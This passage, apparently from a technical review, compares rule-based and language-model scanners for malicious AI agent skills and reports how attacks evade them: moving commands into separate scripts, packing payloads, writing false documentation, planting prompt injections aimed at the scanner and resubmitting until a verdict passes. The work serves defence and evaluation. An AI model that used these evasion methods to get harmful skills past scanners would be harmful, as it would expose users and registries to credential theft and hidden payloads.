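Yang and colleagues also examined why the scanners missed malicious skills. The four rule-only scanners had 1,935 misses between them, counting a skill once for each scanner that missed it. In 1,120 of these (58%), the scanner had no rule for the harmful behaviour, or its rule didn't match the way the skill carried it out. For example, one scanner had no rule to catch a weather skill that also added a login key to the machine's list of trusted keys, while another scanner detected it. ClawHub's engine accounts for over half of these 1,120 misses. Without it, gaps in the rules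 explain 44% of the remaining misses.

Another 482 misses (25%) involved harmful instructions written in prose, with no command for a rule to match. Attacks in one of the datasets, OASB, are mostly in natural language. Using rules alone, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in it and NVIDIA's caught 11.8%. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6 added, they caught 96.8% and 64.5%. In 310 cases (16%), the scanner reported the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill. An attacker can therefore succeed without hiding everything, if the visible part looks minor.

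Ji and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner, which they describe as static, on malicious skills before and after structural rewriting. Its detection rate fell from 98.6% to 10.1% on 622 real malicious skills, and from 64.0% to 5.3% on a separate set of synthetic attacks.

The researchers had tuned the rewriting against this scanner, so these falls are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary attacker would achieve. When they tried an independent evasion method on the synthetic attacks, the scanner caught 84.7%, more than it had caught of the originals. Changing how an attack looks does not help the attacker if the new version happens to match a different rule.

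The starting figure of 98.6% is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner on skills from the same collection of 703, and with rules alone it caught only 23.0%. They had removed duplicates and kept the 148 distinct skills they confirmed as malicious, so a rule that matched one much-copied skill would count for less. But duplicates can't account for the whole difference. Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the 703 skills, and the scanner missed about nine of the rest, so even if it had missed all 81, the total would be about 90. In Yang and colleagues' later study, it missed about 114 distinct skills.

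The two teams may have used different versions of the scanner or different detection thresholds. A language model may also have contributed to the higher figure, even though Ji and colleagues call the scanner static. They report that it used about 5,600 tokens and took 21 seconds per skill. Yang and colleagues found that the scanner's rules used no tokens and took four seconds, while adding GPT-5.4 used 8,200 tokens and took 21.6 seconds. With that model, the scanner caught 98.6% of the 148 skills. If a model did contribute, the fall to 10.1% shows that rewriting defeated the rules and the model together, and the rules alone would have started from a lower detection rate.

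Ji and colleagues recommend keeping static scanning as a quick first filter, but not relying on it to decide whether a skill is safe. In tests by Yang and colleagues, three of the four rule-only scanners took four seconds or less per skill, while every mode that used a language model took more than 20 seconds. Rules can still stop attackers who reuse a known payload unchanged, which leaves fewer packages for slower checks. This helps only if the registry checks packages that pass the rules further instead of approving them.

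## What do language-model scanners see that rules do not, and what do they still miss?

Packages that get past a registry's rules can go on to an LLM-based scanner, which judges whether what a package does fits what it claims to do. The scanner doesn't need a rule for each attack, so rewording or reformatting an attack helps the attacker much less. It can still pass a harmful package because the evidence is missing from the text the model reads, the model accepts a plausible explanation for the harmful step, the code is too tangled to trace, or the model identifies the threat but rates it too low or dismisses it.

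### From files to a verdict

Suppose a skill claims to check the spelling in a diary, but its script also copies diary.txt into the outbox. To examine the skill, an LLM-based scanner builds a prompt from its files, a description of what counts as malicious and a format for the answer. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tests four chat models with such a prompt. The prompt lists credential theft, hidden payloads, deception, sabotage and attempts to override the user's wishes as malicious, and contrasts them with authorised installation, ordinary use of credentials and security testing. It also marks the skill as untrusted text, which matters because an attacker could include a sentence addressed to the scanner.

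For the diary skill, the model might flag the script for copying the whole diary, which checking spelling doesn't require. It gives this finding a category, such as data theft, and a severity. The same finding would apply to the one-line script, the version with a loop, and a plain-English instruction to copy the diary, because all three do something the advertised task doesn't need.

The scanner then has to turn findings into a decision. Yang and colleagues examined four designs:

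| Scanner | What the language model does | What blocks a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Reads the skill in a single prompt and adds its findings to those from the rules | One finding rated high or critical |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Checks each file for particular kinds of attack, then reviews all findings, including those from the rules | A total severity score above a threshold |
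| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Works as an agent that explores the files, compares the code with SKILL.md and reviews its own findings | A safety score of 60 or less out of 100, a cut-off the researchers chose |
| skill-vetter | Follows a written checklist, itself an agent skill, while inspecting every file | The agent's own verdict |

In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove what the rules found. NVIDIA's and Tencent's scanners drop findings that the model can't confirm. This removes false alarms but can also discard correct findings.

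### What the model adds to the rules

Huang and colleagues compared rules and models on the SKILL.md files of 1,947 skills, 1,500 of them malicious. NVIDIA's scanner, using only its rules, caught 10.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 72.1% and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless skills. On a second set of skills, drawn from three collections, the rules caught 1.3% and GPT-5.5 caught 42.8%.

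GPT-5.5 detected some kinds of attack better than others. The 1,500 malicious skills came from collections of very different sizes, and its recall fell to 37.9% when Huang and colleagues gave each sizeable collection equal weight. Longer reasoning made no difference to overall recall (71.1%), but adding eight labelled examples to the prompt raised it to 87.9%, with false alarms at 2.5%. The examples cut the miss rate on one collection from 83% to 3%, but it stayed above 85% on two others. Some of the original misses therefore came from the model's criteria for what counts as malicious, which a few examples can change.

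Scanners that read the whole package can do better. In tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6 had the best overall result, with a recall of 93.0% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. Neither team had rewritten the skills to evade scanners for these comparisons, so the figures are a baseline for judging how well LLM-based scanners withstand rewriting.

### Evidence outside the text

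The clearest rewriting experiment uses SkillScreen, a detector that Huang and colleagues built by training a small language model, rather than prompting one. The model has two billion parameters, and they trained it on 6,814 labelled skills. SkillScreen reads only SKILL.md and gives a score between 0 and 1 for the statement "This AI agent skill is malicious." The researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Each run produced an adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged base model.

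The researchers sampled 200 malicious skills whose attack families did not appear in the training data and had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite each one in two ways. The paraphrase reworded every sentence but kept the commands, web addresses, file paths and names. The "script move" replaced the commands in SKILL.md with references to separate scripts, and reworded the remaining prose so that it no longer described what those commands did. Four adapters scored all three versions. The researchers used two thresholds, 0.5 and a much lower one chosen in advance to catch 99% of malicious skills in a separate validation set.

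| Version of the 200 skills | Average recall, 0.5 threshold | Average recall, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Every sentence paraphrased | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Commands moved out of SKILL.md | 67.5% | 87.0% |

Paraphrasing changed each adapter's recall by at most one percentage point. After the script move, each adapter lost 50 to 72 of the 200 skills at the 0.5 threshold and 23 to 29 at the lower one.

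The experiment distinguishes between changing how the evidence looks and removing it from what the scanner reads. SkillScreen handled new wording as long as the commands stayed in SKILL.md. Moving them out of that file left the skill just as harmful but gave the detector less evidence, and a better model reading the same file would have the same problem.

The script move removed the commands and made the prose blander, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from each change. Moving the commands without changing the prose would have shown this. The paraphrase result is weaker evidence about attacks that depend entirely on prose, because the researchers did not run the skills to check that the reworded instructions still worked.

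It is also unclear why SkillScreen still flagged two-thirds of the skills at the 0.5 threshold after the commands had gone. An instruction to run an unexplained script may be enough to trigger a flag, or the detector may have learned a style that malicious skills in its training data share. Huang and colleagues did not rewrite harmless skills in the same way, so their test can't distinguish these explanations. In a separate test on skills that shared a template and differed only in their commands, SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmful and all 90 harmless ones, so its stability under paraphrasing doesn't prove that it recognizes what the commands do.

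One remedy is to scan the whole package. The researchers trained a version of SkillScreen that also reads supporting files, and it caught 99.0% of malicious packages while wrongly flagging 0.3% of harmless ones. However, the test packages came from the same collection as the training data, and the researchers did not test this version against the script move.

Even a scanner designed to read everything may leave some parts unread. Yang and colleagues found 66 cases in which neither the rules nor the model of one scanner identified the payload. In 39 of these, the skill's instructions exceeded the scanner's size limit, so the model never received them. A registry could run further checks on any package with unread parts. This would be more sensible than blocking the package outright, since harmless packages can be long too.

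A payload can also be present but unreadable. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji and colleagues tested an LLM agent with a simple setup, which they call naive, on real malicious skills. It caught 84.1% of the originals, 79.4% after structural rewriting and 56.6% after packing, which leaves the payload unreadable until the package runs. Structural rewriting lowered the agent's detection rate by 4.7 percentage points and that of Cisco's scanner by 88.5. The researchers had tuned the rewriting to evade Cisco's scanner, and the agent also benefited because restructured code still contains the harmful steps, which a model can follow.

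The agent did 27.5 points worse on packed skills. It probably still caught some of them because the packed block looked suspicious or the surrounding instructions revealed the attack. A payload that a package downloads later from an outside server is even harder to detect, because a scanner that reads only the package can't inspect it.

### Explanations the attacker wrote

Comparing a skill's behaviour with its stated purpose works well only when the description is honest, and in a malicious skill the attacker wrote the description. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising YouTube videos. It told users to copy and run a script from an outside website, supposedly because the skill needed an extra program to extract transcripts. The model DeepSeek-V4 treated this as an ordinary installation step and reported no threat.

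False documentation can also deceive a reviewer. The SkillSentry paper describes a skill named Oura Briefing whose documentation promised a safeguard that its code did not contain, and a reviewer believed the documentation. The diary skill could do the same by promising in SKILL.md to ask before copying anything, while its script copies the diary without asking. Every line of the script might look acceptable to a reviewer who assumes that the user has agreed. To catch the lie, the reviewer has to check whether the script asks.

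Detecting that something is missing is harder than spotting a suspicious command, because there is no text to flag. Rewriting the documentation can also change a verdict without any change to the code. A careful scanner would check each claim in SKILL.md against the scripts. SkillSentry goes further and checks what the skill does when it runs.

Some scanners, by design or by accident, trust the attacker's text too much. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, Tencent's scanner identified a prompt injection, an instruction planted to hijack the agent, but dropped the finding because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions. That assumption is reasonable for an agent using a skill its owner has approved, but not for a scanner deciding whether to approve the skill.

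### Code too tangled to trace

Most research on how obfuscated code affects language models concerns vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws that an attacker could exploit. The broadest study, published by Li and colleagues in December 2025, tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families on vulnerable files before and after GPT-4o rewrote them. A model's answer counted as correct only if it identified the right type of flaw.

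Rewriting the files lowered the success rate by only about one to three percentage points overall. Depending on the dataset, 7.5% to 10.7% of the tests on rewritten files changed from a success to a failure, while 6.4% to 8.1% changed from a failure to a success. Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes helped by removing misleading names or comments that had distracted the model.

Some types of rewriting reduced detection far more than others. Virtualisation, which hides the code behind a custom interpreter, had an attack success rate of about 80% on C and C++ files. Mixing two programming languages came next, at about 75%. On C files, DeepSeek-R1 identified 29% of the flaws in the original code and 5% after virtualisation. The model had to work out how the interpreter behaved before it could tell what the program did.

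Li and colleagues also found that models failed more often when rewriting made a file shorter or simpler than when it made the file more complicated. They argue that simplification can remove context the models rely on. This would be a problem for scanners that treat complexity as the main warning sign.

Three features of the study limit what it can establish:

- The starting point was low. No model identified more than 29% of the flaws in the original C, C++ or Python files, so there was little room for further decline.
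- Its statements about model size conflict. One passage reports that models with fewer than eight billion parameters were the least robust, and another that larger models were often less stable.
- It tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex, on only 40 files, chosen because rewriting had affected other models' results on them most strongly. The agents found more flaws than the plain models but still struggled with virtualisation.

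Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, found a different kind of failure. They took 40 C functions, half vulnerable and half safe, and obfuscated them during compilation with four techniques, including adding branches that never run and replacing simple instructions with longer equivalents. They gave the models the result in LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level language compilers use between source code and the finished program. They asked each model about each function three times and took the majority answer.

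| Model | Recall before | Recall after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 75% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

After obfuscation, recall rose for two of the three models, but all three flagged most of the safe functions. Böke and Torka write that obfuscation led the models to label vulnerable functions as safe more often, but their results show this only for ChatGPT-4o, which missed one more vulnerable function out of 20. The models seem to have treated unfamiliar code as dangerous, so in this test obfuscation mainly left them unable to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. With only 20 functions of each kind, the exact percentages mean little, but false alarms rose sharply for every model.

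*AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 flaws that competition organisers had planted in versions of OpenTitan, an open-source computer chip design. In one of several setups, the model received only a list of differences between the flawed design and the original. In another, it received the flawed code, related code from the original project and a catalogue of known weaknesses.

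The researchers then rewrote the designs without changing their function, and used a formal tool to check that each rewritten section was equivalent to the one it replaced. This is a stronger check than running test cases. With the list of differences, the detection rate fell from 83.3% to 54.3%, and precision, which the researchers call accuracy, fell from 67.2% to 15.5%. With the related code and the catalogue, detection fell from 77.1% to 48.9%, and precision from 69.2% to 15.3%.

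Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models had been comparing text instead of reasoning about security. Their results only partly support this, because the first setup gave the model nothing except the differences, so comparing text was the task. Before rewriting, nearly every difference could point to a planted flaw. Rewriting added many harmless differences, so a model that kept reporting differences as flaws would quickly lose precision. The experiment shows that the models depended on this shortcut, but it doesn't measure how well they would analyse a design without an original for comparison. Someone scanning a new package usually has no clean original either, so the 83.3% is a poor guide to how well a scanner would do.

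### From vulnerabilities to malicious packages

These percentages are not estimates of how often an LLM-based scanner would miss a rewritten malicious package, because finding vulnerabilities is a different task. A vulnerability is often an omission, such as a missing input-length check, in code that otherwise works correctly. Malicious code has to do something, such as open a credential file or contact a server, and this gives a model something to find even when the surrounding logic is hard to follow. Heavy disguise can also be evidence of malice in a small package, but it is not evidence of whether the code contains an accidental flaw.

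Other differences make malicious packages harder to catch. An attacker can keep rewriting a package until a scanner passes it, while two of the three studies applied a fixed set of techniques and the third aimed to protect a competition. Even after a scanner correctly works out that a program sends a file to a server, it must also judge whether the user wanted the file sent.

The general pattern probably carries over. In Ji and colleagues' test on real malicious skills, as in the obfuscation study, most of the loss in detection came from rewriting that put another layer between the text and the behaviour, and ordinary restructuring had much less effect. The two experiments used different models, tasks and rewriting tools, so their agreement is useful evidence, but they are still only two experiments.

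Another reason for caution is that all the models in the three vulnerability studies, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, now have successors. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the SkillScreen comparison, is no longer the company's latest. Newer models may follow tangled code better, but only a new test would show by how much. Even newer models can't recover a command that the scanner never put in the prompt.

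### Threats the scanner identifies and lets through

LLM-based scanners often identify an attack but still fail to flag it. Yang and colleagues compared the scanners' reports and logs with the payloads in the skills the scanners missed. The table leaves out the few misses that were errors in the benchmark's labels. It counts a skill once for each combination of scanner and model that missed it, across three models.

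| Scanner | Misses | Payload not identified | Rated too low | Dismissed or filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 185 | 66 | 119 | 0 |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | 446 | 134 | 203 | 109 |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 16 | 0 | 151 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 47 | 28 | 324 |
| All four | 1,197 | 263 | 350 | 584 |

Of the 1,197 misses, 934 (78%) were failures to act on a finding. A model that got better at spotting payloads, but not at deciding what to do about them, would avoid at most the other 22%.

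A low rating does the most damage in scanners that decide by a fixed formula. The model may correctly describe a suspicious upload but rate it a medium risk, and a scanner that blocks only high risks will let it through. As with rules, raising the ratings would also block harmless skills.

The two agent-based scanners, skill-vetter and AI-Infra-Guard, dismissed findings 475 times, for varied reasons. The most common, in 182 cases, was that the package contained no executable code to carry out the harmful instruction. That reasoning might suit an ordinary software package, but a scanner that requires code as proof would approve the ClawHavoc skills, whose harm was in their setup instructions.

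In another 85 cases, the scanner classified the behaviour as not directly harmful. One skill changed the registry from which the machine would install future packages. The scanner identified the risk of tampered software but did not block the skill, because the change did nothing harmful by itself. Tencent's scanner also classified 120 findings as out of scope, including instructions to bias company valuations, which it treated as a compliance matter. In 29 further cases, a finding from an early stage was missing from the final report.

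Skill-vetter approved some skills on conditions that nobody had met. In one case, it found that a skill downloaded and ran unverified code. It advised the user to remove that step but did not block installation. A person reading the report might follow the advice, but an automated registry that uses only the verdict would publish the skill unchanged.

Verdicts can also vary by chance. Yang and colleagues ran each LLM-based scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on the same skills. On 129 real skills that were especially hard to classify, Tencent's scanner gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3%, NVIDIA's on 57.4%, Skill-vetter on 33.3% and Cisco's on 16.3%. The rates were mostly lower on synthetic skills, and average scores barely changed between runs. But an attacker needs only one favourable verdict, and may get it by resubmitting the same package. Tests of rewritten skills must also allow for this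 variation, because a verdict that changes after rewriting might have changed anyway.

Better instructions can fix some of these errors. The researchers revised skill-vetter's prompt to address the mistakes they had found, then tested it on skills they had not used in the analysis. On SkillSafetyBench, a collection with 154 malicious skills, the average number of misses fell from 52 to 32 with GPT-5.4 and from 103 to 65 with DeepSeek-V4. With Qwen3.6 it rose from 109 to 114, so instructions that help one model may not help another.

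## Why do some scanners catch rewritten attacks only by flagging nearly everything?

To keep its scanner from dismissing real threats, a registry could block any package that shows a suspicious sign. This raises recall and can make the scanner seem to withstand rewriting. But if the scanner also blocks most harmless packages, it hasn't distinguished them from rewritten attacks.

### Seven configurations against four kinds of rewriting

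In August 2026, Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of three existing scanners. Two use NVIDIA's skillspector, one with rules alone and one with a language model added. Three use Cisco's skill-scanner, one with its default rules, one with added data-flow analysis, and one with a language model. The other two run the skill-vetter checklist in the agents Hermes and OpenClaw.

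The researchers used four sets of rewritten harmful skills, each with harmless skills for comparison. In the POISE set, the attack is inserted at a chosen position in the skill. The structural and packed sets use the rewriting methods of Ji and colleagues. In the VulMask-style set, the payload looks like an ordinary programming flaw. Each cell below gives recall, then false positive rate (FPR), in rounded percentages.

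| Configuration | POISE | Structural | Packed | VulMask-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skillspector, rules | 0 / 27 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 26 | 100 / 80 |
| skillspector, language model | 33 / 34 | 49 / 33 | 25 / 35 | 100 / 93 |
| Cisco, default rules | 0 / 7 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Cisco, data flow | 0 / 9 | 4 / 11 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
| Cisco, language model | 70 / 8 | 76 / 20 | 98 / 20 | 28 / 28 |
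| skill-vetter in Hermes | 2 / 14 | 22 / 32 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 0 |
| skill-vetter in OpenClaw | 3 / 14 | 22 / 31 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 0 |

On the VulMask-style set, four configurations flagged nothing. Skillspector caught every harmful skill, but it also flagged 80% of the harmless ones with rules alone and 93.18% with the language model.

Subtracting FPR from recall shows how little the perfect recall means. Suppose a scanner ignores the packages and flags 30% of them at random. On average, its recall and FPR are both 30%, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero for a scanner that flags nothing (0 − 0) and for one that flags everything (100 − 100). A perfect scanner scores 100 points, and a negative score means that the scanner flags harmless packages more often than harmful ones. On the VulMask-style set, the results are:

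- four configurations that flagged nothing: 0 − 0 = 0 points
- Cisco with a language model: 28 − 28 = 0 points
- skillspector with a language model: 100 − 93.18 = 6.82 points
- skillspector with rules alone: 100 − 80 = 20 points

The published percentages imply that skillspector with a language model gave verdicts on 90 skills, 46 harmful and 44 harmless, and flagged 87 of them. The three it passed were harmless, but if a scanner passed three at random, all three would be harmless about one time in nine. The rules-only version passed ten of 100 skills, all harmless, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. It could therefore distinguish the two groups to some extent, but a registry using it would still reject four out of five harmless skills of this kind.

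F1 obscures the problem because a scanner that flags everything in a balanced set still scores 66.7%. The two versions of skillspector had the highest F1 scores of the seven configurations on this set, 71.4% and 69.2%. Li and colleagues treat the configuration with the best F1 on each set as the strongest baseline, so here they compare SkillSentry with a scanner that flags 80% of harmless skills. SkillSentry, which runs each skill, caught 76% of the harmful ones with no false alarms.

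Skillspector's perfect recall did not carry over to the other sets. With rules alone, it caught none of the POISE or packed attacks but still flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills. Fixed rules should give the same verdict on the same files, so the jump in its false positive rate to 80% on the VulMask-style set suggests that the harmless skills there were different. They may have contained real programming flaws, or code that looked like the disguised payloads. Only Cisco's scanner with a language model did much better than chance on the other three sets, scoring 63, 56 and 78 points.

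### Rewriting harmless packages as well

If only the harmful packages in a test are disguised, a scanner can succeed by flagging every disguised package. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, avoided this by running 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless PyPI packages through the same obfuscator, which renamed variables, flattened control flow and encoded strings. They then had GPT-4.1 judge the packages without any extra knowledge.

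| | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before obfuscation | 34 of 2,363 | 115 of 2,394 | 4.8% |
| After obfuscation | 13 of 1,050 | 637 of 1,019 | 62.5% |

GPT-4.1's recall stayed above 98% in both tests, but its false positive rate rose, cutting the gap between recall and false positive rate from about 94 points to 36. High recall alone therefore didn't show that the model could recognize malicious code despite the obfuscation. It could still distinguish malicious from benign packages to some extent, but it flagged most packages that were hard to read.

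The 4.8% false alarm rate on ordinary packages is a better guide to what PyPI would see than the 62.5%, because few real Python packages have gone through an obfuscator like this. The obfuscated set tests whether the model recognises harmful behaviour when the code's appearance no longer helps. The code still contained enough evidence of that behaviour, because the same model flagged only 25 harmless packages and missed ten malicious ones when the researchers gave it known behaviour patterns. GuardDog, a rule-based scanner, also flagged only 25 harmless packages and caught 81.5% of the malicious ones, a gap of 79 points between its catch rate and its false alarm rate. GPT-4.1 alone caught more of the malicious packages but was much worse at telling them apart from harmless ones.

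*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) reports that, on obfuscated code, GPT-4o flagged 62.12% of the harmless packages, while GPT-4o-mini missed 84.86% of the malicious ones. The paper attributes the false alarms partly to random-looking names, which the models treated as evidence of malice. A model that can't follow the code has to make an assumption, and GPT-4o seems to have assumed the code was malicious, while GPT-4o-mini assumed it was harmless. Both models are now old, but the newer GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as GPT-4o.

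*CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on preparing source code for LLM-based scanners, cites earlier work in which an encoded program consistently caused false alarms even though it only printed "Hello, World!"

The same thing happens with packed skills. In a test on synthetic attacks, Ji and colleagues packed both harmful and harmless skills.

| Scanner | Version | Recall | FPR | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
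| Cisco | Original | 64.0% | 2% | 62 points |
| Cisco | Packed | 24.0% | 30% | −6 points |
| Naive agent | Original | 55.3% | 0% | 55 points |
| Naive agent | Packed | 78.7% | 38% | 41 points |

Packing made the naive agent worse at separating harmful from harmless skills, because its recall rose by more than 23 points but its FPR rose by 38. Ji and colleagues explain that the decoder, the code that unpacks the contents, looks malicious. Packed harmless skills also have a decoder, so the agent flags many of them too. The percentages are rough because the researchers had only about 50 harmless skills in each form, but there are too many false alarms to be due to chance.

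### False alarms before any rewriting

Many scanners already flag a large share of harmless skills that nobody has disguised. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested four scanner configurations on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. For the three scanners without a language model, they used a separate set of 560 skills to choose how many alerts would count as a detection, then kept that number fixed.

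| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARA, public rule collections | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 | 10 points |
| Cisco, no language model | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 | 36 points |
| Cisco, language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 | 18 points |
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 | 4 points |

The number of alerts did not reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. YARA averaged 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one, with medians of 55 and 54.5. One likely reason is that some legitimate skills are long, which gives a large rule collection more text to match. Lowering the alert threshold would flag even more harmless skills, and raising it would miss attacks.

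Adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse in this test, though the model was the small Qwen3:8B. Many of the skills labelled harmless came from a public list that the researchers had not checked for security, so some may be mislabelled. This could explain a few of the false alarms, but probably not most of them.

A scanner's false-positive rate can vary widely between studies. Cisco's rules flagged 55% of harmless skills in the study by Truong-Le and colleagues, which counted a single alert of any severity as a detection, but only 12% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which required a finding rated high or critical. The choice of harmless skills also matters. In the SkillSentry paper, skill-vetter in OpenClaw caught about 98% of the malicious skills in both MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, but it flagged 3.88% of the harmless skills in the first benchmark and 49.48% in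 the second.

A scanner can avoid false alarms in a test simply because the harmless skills were easy. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but the researchers had generated those skills to contain no malicious behaviour. The paper acknowledges that real skills, which routinely run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

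Yang and colleagues collected security reports for 85,130 real skills on ClawHub, of which 84,560 had a usable report from skillspector. Skillspector recommended against installing up to 45.8% of those 84,560. It reported at least one problem rated low or above in 91.4% of them and at least one rated high or above in 50.4%. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found high-rated problems in 28.0% of the skills it examined.

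The researchers did not check which of these warnings were correct, but most of skillspector's are almost certainly false, because the 824 malicious skills counted during ClawHavoc made up less than 8% of the registry at the time. The 45.8% is also about twice skillspector's highest false positive rate in the researchers' own benchmark (22.2%), which suggests that published skills look more suspicious than the harmless skills in benchmarks.

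Scanners also rarely flag the same skills as dangerous. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on skills from another registry, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five. Some disagreement is reasonable because the scanners look for different things, but a registry that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would have rejected 19.29% of the skills.

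### What scanners mistake for malice

Combining many checks increases false alarms even if each check is fairly accurate. Suppose a scanner has n independent checks, each of which wrongly flags a share q of harmless packages, and blocks a package if any check objects. The share of harmless packages it blocks is

FPR = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a scanner blocks a package whenever any of its 20 checks matches, and each check wrongly matches 2% of harmless packages, the scanner blocks about a third of harmless packages. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, which real checks aren't, so it is only an illustration. But many scanners do use an any-match rule. SocketAI, an LLM-based scanner in the PyPI study, judges each Python file separately and flags the whole package if it flags any file.

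To learn why individual checks go wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted 2,790 findings by cause, taking up to three from each false alarm.

The largest group, 36%, involved access to credentials or local files. In nearly half of these cases, the skill was using its own service normally. For example, a scanner blocked ClawCall, which makes phone calls for its user, for sending its access key back to the company that had issued it. Operations like this can be legitimate or malicious, so the scanner has to check whose key it is and where it goes. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports the same systematic error in three of a scanner's rules, which flagged skills for reading their own keys and calling their own services. The maintainers did confirm and fix a problem flagged by a fourth, similarly named rule.

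Another 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit, such as commands built from outside input. Insecure code can harm a user, but it is not evidence that the author intended harm. In 54% of these cases, the code used only local inputs. In another 45%, the scanner had misread code or text, for instance by treating a documentation example as something the skill would run. Only 1% of the cases involved input that an attacker could control.

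Confusing flaws with malice probably contributed to skillspector's results on the VulMask-style set. A scanner that does this will catch a payload disguised as a flaw, but it will also flag harmless skills that contain ordinary flaws. In Yang and colleagues' study, exploitable-code patterns accounted for a quarter of skillspector's false-alarm findings when it used rules alone. This confusion doesn't explain why Cisco's scanner, which has 14 rules for such patterns, caught so few VulMask-style attacks. Its rules may look for different flaws.

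Some scanners also treated a mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour as a sign of malice. These mismatches accounted for 12% of the findings. In 43% of these cases the mismatch was real, but it was often just an exaggerated description or unnecessarily broad permissions. In 39%, the scanner was wrong or had too little evidence. For example, Cisco's scanner reported a permission as undeclared because the declaration didn't exactly match the name in the rule.

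Keyword collisions occur when a rule matches a word or pattern that is innocent in context. Words such as "system" and "policy" triggered these collisions, which caused 40% of the findings about supposed attempts to manipulate the agent. A scanner can also misclassify an innocent instruction. One skill included an instruction not to ask for permission before starting the third phase of a task. This was part of the normal workflow, but a scanner flagged it as an attempt to bypass the user's control.

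Scanners for Python packages make similar errors. In the PyPI study, Guo and colleagues found that Bandit4Mal flagged 1,682 files because they contained web addresses, including links to project home pages and documentation. GuardDog's errors came mostly from flagging legitimate code execution, such as running a short file to read a package's version number.

Incomplete inspection accounted for 6% of the findings. Cisco's scanner has a rule that rejects a skill if too little of it could be analysed. Skill-vetter raised concerns about some harmless skills because code was missing or inaccessible, yet it also dismissed some real attacks because they had no executable code. Yang and colleagues recommend treating gaps in an inspection as uncertainty, not as evidence of malice.

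Some of these errors are easy to correct. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter flagged 30.8% of harmless skills in the main comparison, against about 7% with either of two open-weight models. The revised instructions that cut GPT-5.4's misses on SkillSafetyBench also cut its false alarms. On MalSkillBench, the average number of false alarms on 150 harmless skills fell from 66.3 to 8.7, while misses on 150 malicious skills fell from 10.7 to 6.3, so many of the false alarms had not helped the scanner catch more attacks. On SkillTrustBench, false alarms fell from 53 to 15, while misses rose slightly, from 1.3 to 2.0.

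### Should a registry reject code it can't read?

A registry could avoid judging unreadable code by refusing to publish it. In October 2018, Google adopted this policy for Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to its browser (Google, 2018). It reported that more than 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code, which also made reviews harder. Google still allowed minification, which shrinks code by removing spaces and shortening names, because minified code runs faster and is easier to review than obfuscated code.

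The 70% figure is roughly the recall of a rule that rejects all obfuscated extensions. It doesn't give the rule's FPR, which depends on how many harmless extensions contained obfuscated code. It also covers only the extensions that Google blocked, so it omits any malicious ones that got through.

A stronger argument for having registries refuse packed skills is that attackers must then use forms of rewriting that a language model can follow more easily. In Ji and colleagues' test on real malicious skills, packing reduced the naive agent's recall far more than structural rewriting did. An honest developer can usually resubmit readable code, but an attacker who does so exposes the payload.

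The policy also covers code that is too large to analyse. *CASHEWS* describes a June 2026 campaign that compromised several otherwise harmless packages. One of them, with more than 100,000 downloads a week, held its payload in an encoded list of over 1.3 million numbers. The file was 4.5 megabytes, too large for many language models to read at once. A registry could refuse such a file without decoding it.

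The same rule would block some legitimate software. *CASHEWS* also describes a harmless package that a model flagged because it stored bundled code as an encoded string. Ji and colleagues warn that refusing opaque, random-looking files would block legitimate binary assets, which are non-text files such as images and trained models. They add that such a rule would not close the gap between what scanners read and what agents do, since structural rewriting leaves everything in readable files.

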